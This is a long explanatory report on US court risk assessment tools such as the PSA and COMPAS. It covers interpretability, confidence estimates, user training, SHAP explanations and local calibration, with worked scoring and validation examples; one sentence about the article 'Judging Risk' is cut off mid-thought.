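# Interpretability, calibrated confidence and user training as requirements for risk assessment tools in courts

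## The tools and the three requirements

A risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, into an estimate of how likely that person is to, for example, miss a court hearing or be arrested again. Judges, probation officers and parole boards across the United States consult these tools. Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *National Landscape*, which draws on a database of more than 1,000 counties, reports that at least one county in almost every state uses them before trial.

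In April 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of more than 80 companies, civil society groups and academic laboratories, set out ten requirements for risk assessment tools in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. Three of the ten concern the people who use the tools: predictions must be easy to interpret, tools should include a confidence estimate with each prediction, and users must attend training.

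### From arrest to parole

Suppose police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest a 22-year-old man for burglary. He has one earlier conviction and missed a hearing last year. Before a judge decides on his release, a county employee enters his record into the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor point score. Dane County had two people doing this work when the Wisconsin Law Journal (2020) interviewed one of them. The nine facts come from administrative data, according to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021) by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that supports the tool's users. If a missed hearing is recorded wrongly, the error therefore carries into the result. Staff work from APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022), which sets the definition of every factor but leaves each jurisdiction to name its own data sources and settle uncommon cases.

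The judge receives two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for a new violent arrest that is either present or absent. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that a locally written table then matches the scores to conditions of release, and that the judge may depart from the table. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also argue over the release decision. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a public explainer from California, describes the score as one item that the judge considers alongside those arguments and the person's circumstances.

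If a court convicts the man, the presentence report may include a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool with many more inputs. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed this in *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, provided that the score does not decide the sentence and comes with written cautions. In Virginia, prosecutors and probation officers fill in sentencing guideline worksheets, which for some nonviolent offences include a risk assessment, and the judge must say in court that he or she has reviewed them. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes seminars that also prepare defence lawyers to challenge the worksheets' accuracy.

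A risk score alone can prevent a prisoner from being considered for parole. Under a 2024 Louisiana law, the parole board will consider people already in prison only if their risk score is low. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk’* (2025) described a man who was ineligible because of his moderate score. In later reporting, ProPublica found no other state that automatically bars people from parole because of a risk score. It also noted that the score does not account for a prisoner's efforts at rehabilitation and that its makers did not intend it for individual parole decisions.

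Who picks the tool also depends on the stage of the case. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment* surveyed 43 states in 2017. Pretrial tools were most often a local choice (54% of responses), while 90% of responses on parole supervision described a single statewide standard. Local choice can lead to different tools within one state. California Courts' *Pretrial Release* lists validation studies for the state's pilot counties that cover four different pretrial tools. The national survey also found that 58% of the tools states had bought had no local validation, meaning they had not been tested on people from the jurisdiction that used them. For decisions on release from prison, states were evenly split between tools with local validation and tools without it. Only ten states answered that question, so the figure is rough, but release is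 the stage at which Louisiana later gave a score the most power.

### What the tools compute

Most of these tools are far simpler than the inscrutable artificial intelligence that public debate often takes them for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found that most deployed instruments rest on older actuarial statistics. Some are checklists whose items and weights researchers chose from theory and earlier studies. Others come from logistic regression, a standard method that weights each fact by how strongly it went with the outcome in past cases, then adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. The PSA's points appear to be regression results rounded to whole numbers. COMPAS is proprietary, but outsiders who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Louisiana's parole score is the same kind of tool, since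 its developers told LSU, the state university, that they were using logistic regression for new, separate versions for men and women.

Machine learning, in which a computer tries many candidate formulas and keeps the one that predicts best, is rare in risk assessment tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world case, a system at the Pennsylvania parole board that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Their explanation is that machine learning gains most from rich data such as images or text, while a criminal record fits in a few columns of data. In simulations, machine learning has outperformed older methods only some of the time.

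The risk assessment tools in most courts use arithmetic that would fit on a page. If a judge or defendant cannot interpret a prediction, the cause is more likely to be a trade secret, a confusing label or a lack of instruction than the mathematics.

Five terms recur in any discussion of what the arithmetic yields.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | The number the tool produces, which may or may not be a probability | A score of 8 out of 10 can mean "riskier than 70% of a comparison group", with an actual rearrest rate of 25% |
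| Risk category | A label for a range of scores | A county calls scores of 5 and 6 "high" |
| Base rate | The share of a whole group to whom the event happens | Police rearrest 150 of 1,000 released defendants: 15% |
| AUC | The chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than one who did not; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking | At 0.70, the tool ranks about 70 of 100 such pairs correctly |
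| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates | Of 100 people given a 20% chance, about 20 have the event |

A tool can do well on calibration and fail on AUC, or the reverse. A tool that gave all 1,000 defendants in the table a 15% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it would not distinguish between them. If a programmer halved every probability in a good tool, its AUC would stay the same, but every number a judge read would be wrong. Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is also misleading when the outcome is rare. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a violent crime that 1% of people will commit, where a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 99% accurate but identifies none of the people who will commit the crime.

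A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Those values are well above chance (0.5) but far from perfect (1.0). Very few validation studies report calibration, so courts know roughly how well the tools rank people by risk, but much less often whether a predicted risk of 20% matches the actual rate.

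### Why the Partnership on AI wrote its report

California's Senate Bill 10 prompted the work. The law would have ended money bail and required courts to use risk assessment tools when deciding whom to detain before trial. By the time of publication, a referendum campaign funded by the bail bond industry had put the law on hold until a vote in 2020. Mapping Pretrial Injustice recorded that many counties were using such tools anyway. The Partnership widened its inquiry to the whole country. About 30 to 40 of its partner organisations contributed text or suggestions, but the result does not bind them.

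Requirements 1 to 3 are that training data measure the intended variables, that developers measure and reduce bias in the model, and that tools keep distinct predictions separate. Requirements 4 to 6 are that predictions be easy to interpret, that they come with confidence estimates, and that users attend training. Requirements 7 to 10 are that policymakers make sure the tools reflect public policy goals, that designs and data be open to outside review, that records let a defendant reproduce and challenge a score, and that jurisdictions audit the tools after adoption. The accompanying press release, the Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), says policymakers should either keep the tools out of decisions to incarcerate or find ways to resolve the requirements through standards.

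Requirements 4, 5 and 6 form a group because all three are meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The Partnership on AI saw the *Loomis* cautions as a first attempt at a remedy but judged them insufficient. Judges may stop noticing a warning that opens every report, and the warning does not help them interpret a particular score.

Automation bias may be only half of the problem. A footnote to the same passage cites fieldwork by the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found legal professionals shielding their own judgment from the tools; one former prosecutor told her he had not put much stock in the scores because he did not know how anyone produced them. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, likewise sets out to explain *Judging Risk*|

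In practice, officials often fail to use the tools consistently. An interface that only made judges more sceptical of the score would not help a judge who already ignores it.

### Requirements 4, 5 and 6

Requirement 4 covers both how a tool calculates its predictions and how it presents them. Users should be able to see how each input contributes to the prediction and how much changing that input would change the result. The presentation should be clear and not misleading for judges, clerks, lawyers and defendants. The Partnership on AI accepts either an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can follow and repeat, or a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate account of what drove a more complex model's output. Most courts don't need the second option because so few complex models are in use.

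People who see a risk scale with five levels tend to assume that the levels divide the range evenly, so that level 1 means a risk of 0% to 20% and level 5 a risk above 80%. The Partnership cites a study by Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues of the PTRA, a five-level pretrial tool. Of the defendants at the highest level, 35% missed court or were rearrested before trial. A judge who took level 5 to mean a risk above 80% would have estimated more than twice the actual rate.

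Under Requirement 5, tools should give a confidence estimate, a statement of how far a prediction could be off. Suppose that a tool puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 60%. The developers may be able to place that chance between 55% and 65%, or only between 30% and 90%, and the bare "60%" hides the difference. The Partnership would bar any tool that cannot supply good measures of certainty, both in general and for the individual. It names three sources of doubt:

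- Small samples and outliers. Developers can refit the tool on many resampled versions of its data and report the spread, for example an 80% likelihood that a person's chance lies between 20% and 50%.
- Disagreement over how to correct for bias. Different corrections yield different predictions, which could serve as upper and lower bounds.
- Flaws in the data themselves. Estimating these takes new, high-quality data from a second source.

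Only the resampling method is routine, and any flaws in the original data also affect its error bars. A badly biased estimate can therefore have a narrow interval.

Requirement 6 assigns training by role. Clerks and pretrial staff must learn to code a person's record correctly. Judges and lawyers need regular training on what the tool does, what its scores and categories mean, how often it is wrong, and how to challenge a classification. They probably also need some basic teaching on confidence intervals.

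The Partnership did not know how to meet two of its own requirements. It called showing users uncertainty an open problem in some respects, and suggested that training courses test people on simulated cases in the meantime. It also said that choosing effective training would take more research into how the tools affect human decisions. Six years later, *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) repeated the demand that uncertainty be stated, especially for a defendant whose unusual record has few parallels in the data. It still described calculating and communicating that uncertainty as active areas of research.

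### The objection from biased data

Many opponents of the tools think that this attention to interfaces overlooks a more important problem in the data. Police arrest some groups more often than others for the same conduct, and a tool trained on arrests will reproduce that difference however clearly a screen presents the results. In *Policy Position Brief*, written for the Bail Project, Cherson (2022) argues that pretrial algorithms disproportionately harm people of colour. Better presentation could even make matters worse by giving a skewed score more authority.

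The Partnership on AI largely agrees. Its first requirement starts from the problem that nobody can observe who has committed a crime, so records of arrests and convictions have to stand in for it. The gap between crimes and records is small for bank robbery, because banks report nearly all robberies, but large for marijuana possession, where Black Americans are arrested much more often than white Americans despite similar rates of use. Correcting for this gap would require a second source of data on crime, such as victim surveys, and a way to tell whether the correction had worked. The Partnership knew of no tool built with either, and some of its experts doubted that sufficient data could ever exist. It offered its ten requirements as a minimum standard to be met together, so a good display does not make up for failing Requirement 1.

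Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) shows that agreeing to requirements in principle can take little commitment. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA, endorsed the list within days, although the Partnership believed that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on every point.

The objection refutes any claim that Requirements 4 to 6 make a tool fair, but they are still useful. A judge who reads "chance of a new arrest" instead of "danger" at least knows what the data measured. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for defence counsel to be able to inspect the inputs to a client's score and challenge any part of the calculation, including data that reflect institutional racism. That would be very hard if nobody could explain the score.

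### Four meanings of "works"

Whether the three requirements work depends on what they are for, and the word has at least four meanings here.

A requirement may work in any of four senses. The first is that *the user understands* the score, which a researcher can test by asking a judge what a score of 4 means and comparing the answer with the observed rate. The second is that *the user predicts better*, so that a judge's own forecasts come closer to what defendants go on to do. The third is that *the user decides better*. This is harder to establish because a decision also depends on how much risk justifies detention, which can't be determined from data. The fourth is that *the defendant can contest* the score, as when the man in Dane County finds that the missed hearing on his record belongs to someone else and his lawyer gets the score recalculated.

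Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the next. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a related point about the tools, which may predict well without outperforming judges, and may outperform judges without improving their decisions when used as advice. Likewise, a judge can understand a score perfectly and set the same bail as before. Correcting one man's record can free him without changing any average that a researcher would measure. In Louisiana, a risk category can bar a prisoner from going before the parole board. The board's understanding of the score cannot help a prisoner it never sees, so the chance to contest the score matters most there.

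## Showing how a score is computed

To contest a score, a defendant or lawyer has to know how the tool computed it. With an interpretable model, such as a table of points, the calculation is the explanation. A post-hoc explanation of a complex model comes from a separate calculation, and it can be misleading even when the model's prediction is sound.

### Scoring one defendant by hand

The PSA is an interpretable model. *Public Safety Assessment* (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2020) gives the points for every factor and the tables that convert totals into scores. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for a nonviolent offence. He has a pending charge, one prior misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years. He has no violent convictions or older missed hearings, and has never been sentenced to incarceration.

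| Fact | Points: missed court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

The results in the last row come from the conversion tables. For missed court, 3 or 4 points give a score of 4. For a new arrest, 7 or 8 points give a score of 5. The violence flag appears at 4 points or more.

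APPR's scoring manual defines a pending charge as one that has not reached final disposition at the time of the current arrest. A case in pre-charge diversion, where a person enters a programme before anyone files charges in court, does not count. If the man's earlier arrest led to such a programme, the assessor should not have marked it as pending.

Correcting the false entry lowers his new-arrest total from 7 to 4 and his new-arrest score from 5 to 3. His missed-court total falls from 4 to 3, but both totals convert to a score of 4. He has no violence flag before or after the correction. If the current offence had been violent, it would have added 2 points to his violence total, giving him 4 points and a flag with the false entry, or 3 points and no flag without it.

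The same table shows how his scores would change if the facts of his case were different. Without the misdemeanour conviction, his new-arrest score would be 4 instead of 5. A past sentence of incarceration would add 2 points and raise the new-arrest score to 6. A second recent missed hearing would bring the point total to 8, which would leave the new-arrest score at 5 but raise the missed-court score from 4 to 5. If police had arrested him at 23, he would not get the 2 points for age, and his new-arrest score would be 4.

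APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids assessors to calculate scores by hand, to avoid human error, and requires every report to list the person's result on each of the nine factors. Mistakes are therefore most likely to be in the inputs. Assessors in Dane County told the Wisconsin Law Journal that duplicate records and warrants issued in error can produce bad results. Defence lawyers can recalculate a score with *PSA Scoring Grids*, a one-page grid from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The grid counts a past sentence of incarceration only if it lasted 14 days or more, so a lawyer checking a score needs the definitions as well as the points.

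In July 2017 a San Francisco judge followed the PSA's recommendation and released a 19-year-old arrested on a gun charge, KPBS (2017) reported. Five days later he took part in a robbery in which a 71-year-old photographer died. A court later sentenced him and a second attacker to life without parole, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*. KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* found that staff had left out an earlier incarceration in a neighbouring county, worth 2 points. With those points, the local table would have recommended against release.

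Because the weights are public, people could calculate afterwards exactly how much the omission changed the score, but nobody did so before the release. Published weights only help if someone checks the inputs against the record in time. In this case, the prosecutor told the court that he had reviewed the assessment and that it appeared to account for everything in his file.

### Learning a points table from data

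According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the whole numbers in the PSA's table appear to be rounded odds ratios. An odds ratio is the factor by which a fact, such as a pending charge, multiplies the odds of the predicted event. The regression multiplies these ratios, but the table adds them as points, so the table only approximates the fitted model.

Newer methods search for the best table directly. RiskSLIM, developed by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, first turns each fact into yes-or-no questions, such as "aged 22 or younger?" or "three or more prior arrests?". It then searches for a small set of questions and whole-number points whose totals correspond to accurate probabilities. A related method, CORELS, produces a short list of if-then rules. In a made-up example, if the person is under 21 and has two or more prior arrests, the list predicts a new arrest; otherwise, it predicts none.

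Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models. They used 1,956 records from Broward County, Florida, and about 250,000 from Kentucky. For each place, they predicted six kinds of new offence, from drug crimes to violent ones, over six months and over two years, which made 12 prediction problems. They compared standard machine-learning methods with four interpretable ones, including RiskSLIM, and with the PSA. In Broward they could also test COMPAS.

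The best interpretable model and the best complex model performed almost equally well on every problem. Their AUCs differed by 0.004 to 0.015 in Kentucky and by 0.002 to 0.026 in Broward. Even at the largest gap, the better model ranks fewer than three more pairs correctly in every 100.

However, the interpretable models that came closest would not fit in a one-page table. One of them, the Explainable Boosting Machine, draws a separate curve for each fact and adds up the heights of the curves, along with adjustments for some pairs of facts. A judge can see from the age curve how risk falls as people get older, but few people could add up all the curves without software. RiskSLIM, which does produce a table, did worse than the other interpretable models in Kentucky, and the PSA beat it by 0.003 on general reoffending over two years. That finding is more credible because Rudin is an author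 of both the study and RiskSLIM.

Keeping a model open to inspection reduces accuracy very little on data like these, while keeping it simple enough to add up by hand can reduce it somewhat. The paper's claim that interpretable models outperform the PSA and COMPAS needs more caution. Wang and colleagues trained their models on local records, while the PSA uses the same weights everywhere, and they found that models lose accuracy when moved to a new place. In Kentucky, they also predicted charges that led to a conviction within a fixed period, whereas the PSA's developers built it to predict arrests before trial. These differences may explain some of the PSA's shortfall.

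### How SHAP explains one prediction

When a model is too complex to read, developers often use a feature-attribution method, which divides a prediction among the facts behind it. The best known is SHAP, which is based on the theory of how players in a cooperative game should share their winnings. SHAP starts from a reference case and adds the person's facts one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. Because the order affects the changes, SHAP averages each fact's changes over every possible order.

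The man's missed-court score is small enough to work through. A defendant with a clean record scores 1 and he scores 4, so SHAP has three levels to divide among his pending charge, his conviction and his missed hearing. Three facts can enter in six orders:

| Order in which the facts enter | Score at each step | Change when the pending charge enters |
|---|---|---|
| Pending charge, conviction, missed hearing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
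| Pending charge, missed hearing, conviction | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 1 |
| Conviction, pending charge, missed hearing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Missed hearing, pending charge, conviction | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 1 |
| Conviction, missed hearing, pending charge | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 0 |
| Missed hearing, conviction, pending charge | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 0 |

The average change for the pending charge is 4/6, or about 0.67 of a level. The conviction also gets 0.67 and the missed hearing gets 1.67, which brings the total to 3. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the general formula, which in simplified notation is:

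φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of fact *i*, *n* is the number of facts, and *f* is the model's prediction. The sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. With 20 facts there are more than two quintillion orders, so software uses shortcuts. For models made of decision trees, one shortcut gives the exact answer.

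A simpler method removes one fact and runs the tool again. For the same man, it gives the pending charge a share of zero, because his missed-court score is 4 with or without the charge. SHAP gives the charge 0.67. Both figures are correct, because SHAP divides responsibility for the whole score among the facts, while removing a fact shows how the score would change if somebody corrected the record. A lawyer who read the SHAP figure as a forecast would wrongly expect the correction to lower the missed-court score.

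Methods can also disagree because they compare the person with different people. If the person and the reference defendant both have a pending charge, SHAP attributes none of the score to the charge. LIME, another common method, makes up cases that resemble the person's, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Its answer depends on how close a made-up case must be to count as similar. If a court used either method, someone would have to set the reference case or the similarity cutoff in advance, or each side could pick the one that suited its argument.

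### What secrecy prevents in COMPAS

COMPAS is hard to check because it is complicated and its owner keeps part of the calculation secret. As Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) describe in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, staff collect answers to 137 questions, which the software combines into subscales such as history of violence or vocation and education. The published formula for the violence score multiplies three subscales, the person's age and their age at first arrest by weights and adds the results. A higher value for either age lowers the score. The owner discloses which questions belong to each subscale, but not how the answers are combined or what the weights are.

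Longer forms are more likely to contain errors. If 1% of entries are wrong and errors are independent, a 137-question form contains about 1.4 wrong entries on average, and roughly three forms in four contain at least one. At the same rate, fewer than one in ten PSA assessments would have an error in any of the nine factors. Rudin and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the problem when they warn that a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every 137-question form.

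Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose parole board saw a COMPAS score, found one of these errors on his form only after the board had denied him parole. Without knowing the weights, he could not show that the error had affected his score, so he could not get the decision changed. The man in the PSA example, by contrast, can prove with one line of arithmetic that the false pending charge raised his score by two levels.

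Secrecy also hides errors that favour the defendant. Rudin and colleagues found people in Broward County who had long or serious records but the lowest possible score, including a man with past charges of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. Someone may have left out part of his history, or his answers about work and education may have lowered his score. The researchers thought a data error was more likely, but nobody outside the company can check.

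Outsiders have tried to reconstruct the calculation, most of them using the data behind *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). For that investigation, ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County. The Partnership on AI credited this one dataset with much of the technical research on fairness published in the following two years.

Rudin and colleagues tested the company's published formula, in which the score changes linearly with age. If the formula is right, people with a single arrest and the least risky answers should have the lowest possible score for their age, and a chart of scores against age should have a straight lower edge. Instead, the lower edge for the general score fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The actual calculation therefore seems not to match the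 company's documentation.

The shape of that line matters for the dispute about race. Angwin and colleagues had reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score for general reoffending, after adjusting for age, sex and criminal history. Their adjustment assumed a straight line for age. Rudin and colleagues argued that, because Black defendants in the data were younger on average, a wrong curve for age could show up as an effect of race. When they removed their own estimate of the age effect and modeled what remained, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506 with the best-fitting method.

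This does not settle the matter either, because Rudin and colleagues had no data from the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on drug use, and answers to questions like these may well differ by race. ProPublica's finding that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate for white defendants does not depend on the disputed adjustment. Researchers have argued for years over competing guesses about how age enters the formula, which anyone could look up if the company published the weights.

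### Should a complex model be allowed?

Rudin argues that courts should not use models that need explaining from outside. Her main argument is that courts gain nothing from such models. If an interpretable model predicts reoffending as well as a complex one, the complexity only makes mistakes harder to find. The attempts to explain COMPAS support her second argument, that an outside account of a model can be wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers who fit a simple formula to a hidden model's scores may attribute to age an effect that comes from a survey question they never saw. She and her colleagues also regard openness as a kind of fairness in itself, because a person facing a life-changing decision should receive an explanation that can be verified.

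The Partnership on AI was more permissive and accepted post-hoc explanations under its Requirement 4. It cautioned that interpretability may not mean restricting a tool to an "interpretable" but less accurate form. This caution assumes that simpler models predict less accurately. The 24 comparisons in Broward and Kentucky give little support for that assumption when the data are criminal records, though it might hold for richer data.

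The Partnership's other requirements rule out most of what Rudin objects to, which brings the two positions closer together. Requirement 8 bars governments from deploying proprietary tools that rely on trade secrets to prevent transparency, and Requirement 9 calls for unalterable records that let an auditor repeat the calculation. COMPAS with a SHAP chart attached would fail both. Rudin and the Partnership still disagree about complex models whose code and data are public.

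Rudin's case is weaker there than against secrecy. The most accurate interpretable models also need software, so a lawyer would depend on a computer either way. But the curves of an Explainable Boosting Machine are the model itself, so a lawyer who reads them correctly knows how each fact affects the score. A SHAP chart shows one way of dividing up a prediction, and another method may divide it differently.

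Companies can argue for secrecy on the grounds that they would have less reason to invest in building tools if their intellectual property were not protected. Rudin and colleagues reply that academics have always been willing to build models for criminal justice at no cost to the system. The PSA partly supports this, since a philanthropy paid scientists to develop the tool and publishes its weights.

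### Do explanations help users?

An explanation may be faithful to the model without improving anyone's decisions. Lukassen and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments that show this. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's wrong recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of person and system. Jesus and colleagues found the same year that people given SHAP or LIME explanations were less accurate than people given only the raw data. User satisfaction is also poor evidence that an explanation works. In two 2025 studies, Shymanski and colleagues found that users were as satisfied with placebo explanations, which look informative but contain nothing useful, as with explanations they could act on.

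Developers also use language models to turn SHAP figures into readable paragraphs, and a vendor could easily attach one to a risk score. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether such paragraphs help, using a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations for 60 forecasts and then acted as the readers. Across five tasks and 2,730 judgments, the paragraphs never improved accuracy.

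In the first task, readers judged whether a forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP figures and the model's general accuracy statistics, and 39.2% of the time with a written explanation added, a difference that chance could easily explain. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without the explanation and 3.92 with it, which chance could also explain. But 3.92 was clearly higher than the 3.33 average among readers who had only the basic facts of the forecast.

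This task was a weak test of whether explanations can help. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had a medium error, so a reader who always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time, a higher score than any group achieved. The readers may have been unable to do the task no matter what help they were given.

Two of the other tasks are more relevant to courts. In one, placebo text also raised readers' confidence, so the increase came from having something to read rather than from its content. In the other, the researchers gave the forecasting model abnormal inputs and asked readers whether its prediction was reliable. Readers given an explanation were worse at spotting the unreliable predictions. A fluent paragraph about a false pending charge might likewise make a lawyer less likely to notice the error, by making the charge seem like a valid reason for the score.

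That is a hypothesis about people, but these readers were two language models, both since superseded, judging electricity forecasts. The result does not show how lawyers and judges would respond to written explanations, but it gives courts a reason to test this before adopting such explanations.

### Three tests with defence lawyers

To test whether a report is clear, a court can give defence lawyers real reports with the names removed and watch what they can do with them. The court would learn more this way than by asking users whether the report is clear, which would measure their satisfaction. It should set the pass mark beforehand, for example that nine lawyers in ten must succeed.

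A court can test whether a lawyer is able to recompute the score by providing the report, the published rules and a time limit. The PSA should pass, because the report has to list all nine factor results and the weights are public. COMPAS fails because lawyers don't have the weights. If a model is open but complex, a lawyer can repeat the calculation by running the software. That satisfies Requirement 9 but doesn't show that the lawyer understands the calculation, so the court has to decide whether to test for repetition or understanding.

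To test whether lawyers can find errors, the court gives each of them several files, some with a planted mistake, such as the man's diverted case wrongly marked as pending. Other files should leave out something that belongs in the record, as staff did in San Francisco. Some should contain no error, so that a lawyer who objects to everything does not pass.

Even the PSA could fail this test if its report contained only the required minimum. A line reading "pending charge: yes" gives the lawyer nothing to compare with the court record. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller report used in Utah, which also lists the events in the person's criminal history that produced each value. Omissions are harder to catch because the lawyer has to find the missing event in the full record.

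A good result would still not guarantee that anyone checks a live case. In the Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, a judge used paper files to make the first decision on release, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. A mistake in the report could affect that decision before the defence had a chance to point it out.

**Can the lawyer say what would change the result?** For the 21-year-old, the right answer is that removing the pending charge lowers the new-arrest score from 5 to 3 and leaves the missed-court score at 4. The questions should include facts that make no difference, because an attribution chart is most likely to mislead lawyers about those. If lawyers given a SHAP chart often predict that the missed-court score will fall, the chart has failed, even if every figure in it is correct. A complex model could do better with a form that lets the lawyer change one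 input and run the tool again. COMPAS doesn't give the defence its weights, and in Rodríguez's case the defence had no other way to show how a corrected entry would have changed the score.

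## Checking predicted probabilities against outcomes

A lawyer can recompute a score to check that the court applied the formula as written, but the formula may still give the wrong probabilities for people in that county. If a tool gives 400 people a 10% chance of being arrested again, the county can only find out whether that is right by waiting and counting how many of them are arrested. A local validation consists mostly of this counting.

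### A validation in one county

In a hypothetical county, a pretrial tool gives each defendant a probability of a new arrest. Before looking at results, the county has to decide which events to count and for how long. When Angwin and colleagues checked COMPAS in Broward County, they counted new charges over two years, including misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. Excluding misdemeanours would have lowered the count. The period also has to match the prediction, because a tool that forecasts six months will seem to underestimate risk if the county counts arrests over two years. This county counts any arrest for a new offence within six months of release, even if the original case closes sooner.

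The sample is all 1,000 people whom judges released in one year. For each person, the county uses the probability that the software printed at the time, because staff would miss any fault in the software if they recalculated the probabilities from the published formula. If a tool's scores are not probabilities, as with the PSA, someone has to state in advance what arrest rate each score stands for so that staff can compare it with the outcomes.

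Staff then sort people by predicted probability and compare each group's prediction with what happened.

| Predicted rate | People | Expected arrests | Observed arrests | Observed rate | 95% interval for the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 32 | 8% | 6% to 11% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 45 | 15% | 11% to 19% |
| 35% | 200 | 70 | 50 | 25% | 20% to 31% |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 38 | 38% | 29% to 48% |
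| All | 1,000 | 225 | 165 | 16.5% | 14% to 19% |

The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each group's observed rate. They do not measure the uncertainty about any one member of a group. In the lowest group, the prediction of 10% lies inside the interval, so the gap could be due to chance. In the other three groups, the prediction lies above the interval, so the tool's predictions are almost certainly too high.

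However, the tool ranks the groups correctly, since each has a higher arrest rate than the one before. Its AUC is 0.68, which is typical of tools in use. Reporting only the AUC would not have revealed any problem with the tool.

The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of arrests that happened by the number the tool predicted. In this county it is 165 / 225 = 0.73. A ratio of 1 would mean that the tool predicted the correct total. Allowing for chance, the county's ratio could plausibly lie between about 0.63 and 0.84, which is clearly below 1.

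The calibration slope measures whether the tool exaggerates the differences between people. A statistician fits this equation to the outcomes:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here *p* is the probability that the tool gave, *q* is the probability that fits the outcomes best, and *b* is the slope. If the predictions are right, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. A slope below 1 means that the tool exaggerates differences in risk between people, and a slope above 1 means that it understates them. In this county *b* is 0.82, so the tool may exaggerate differences somewhat. The 95% interval runs from about 0.61 to 1.03, which includes 1, so 1,000 people are too few to be sure.

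Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group. The gaps are 2, 5, 10 and 17 percentage points, so the error is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 17 = 6 points. Unlike in the observed-to-expected ratio, overestimates in one group cannot cancel underestimates in another. The error depends on how staff define the groups, and small groups produce gaps by chance even when a tool is perfectly calibrated.

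### Subgroups and a simple correction

The county should repeat the comparison for men and women, for racial groups, for age bands and for any group the tool handles by a separate rule. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a tool which treats women like men may overestimate women's risk. Suppose the 300 people in the 20% group include 60 women, of whom police arrest 6, and 240 men, of whom they arrest 39. The rates are 10% and 16%, which fits that research, but with only 60 women the interval for their rate runs from about 5% to 20%, so the difference could be chance. To measure a rate near 15% to within 3 percentage points, the county would need about 540 people in that subgroup. A small county may have to pool several years of data or combine its data with its neighbours'.

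The simplest correction is to multiply every probability by the observed-to-expected ratio. The predictions of 10%, 20%, 35% and 55% become 7%, 15%, 26% and 40%, and the expected calibration error falls from 6 points to 0.7. This overstates the improvement, because the county calculated the ratio from the same 1,000 people. A fair test would apply the same ratio to next year's releases. The method also fails when a tool has greatly underestimated risk, since a ratio of 1.5 would turn 70% into 105%. In that case the statistician corrects the odds instead, using the fitted values of *a* and *b*.

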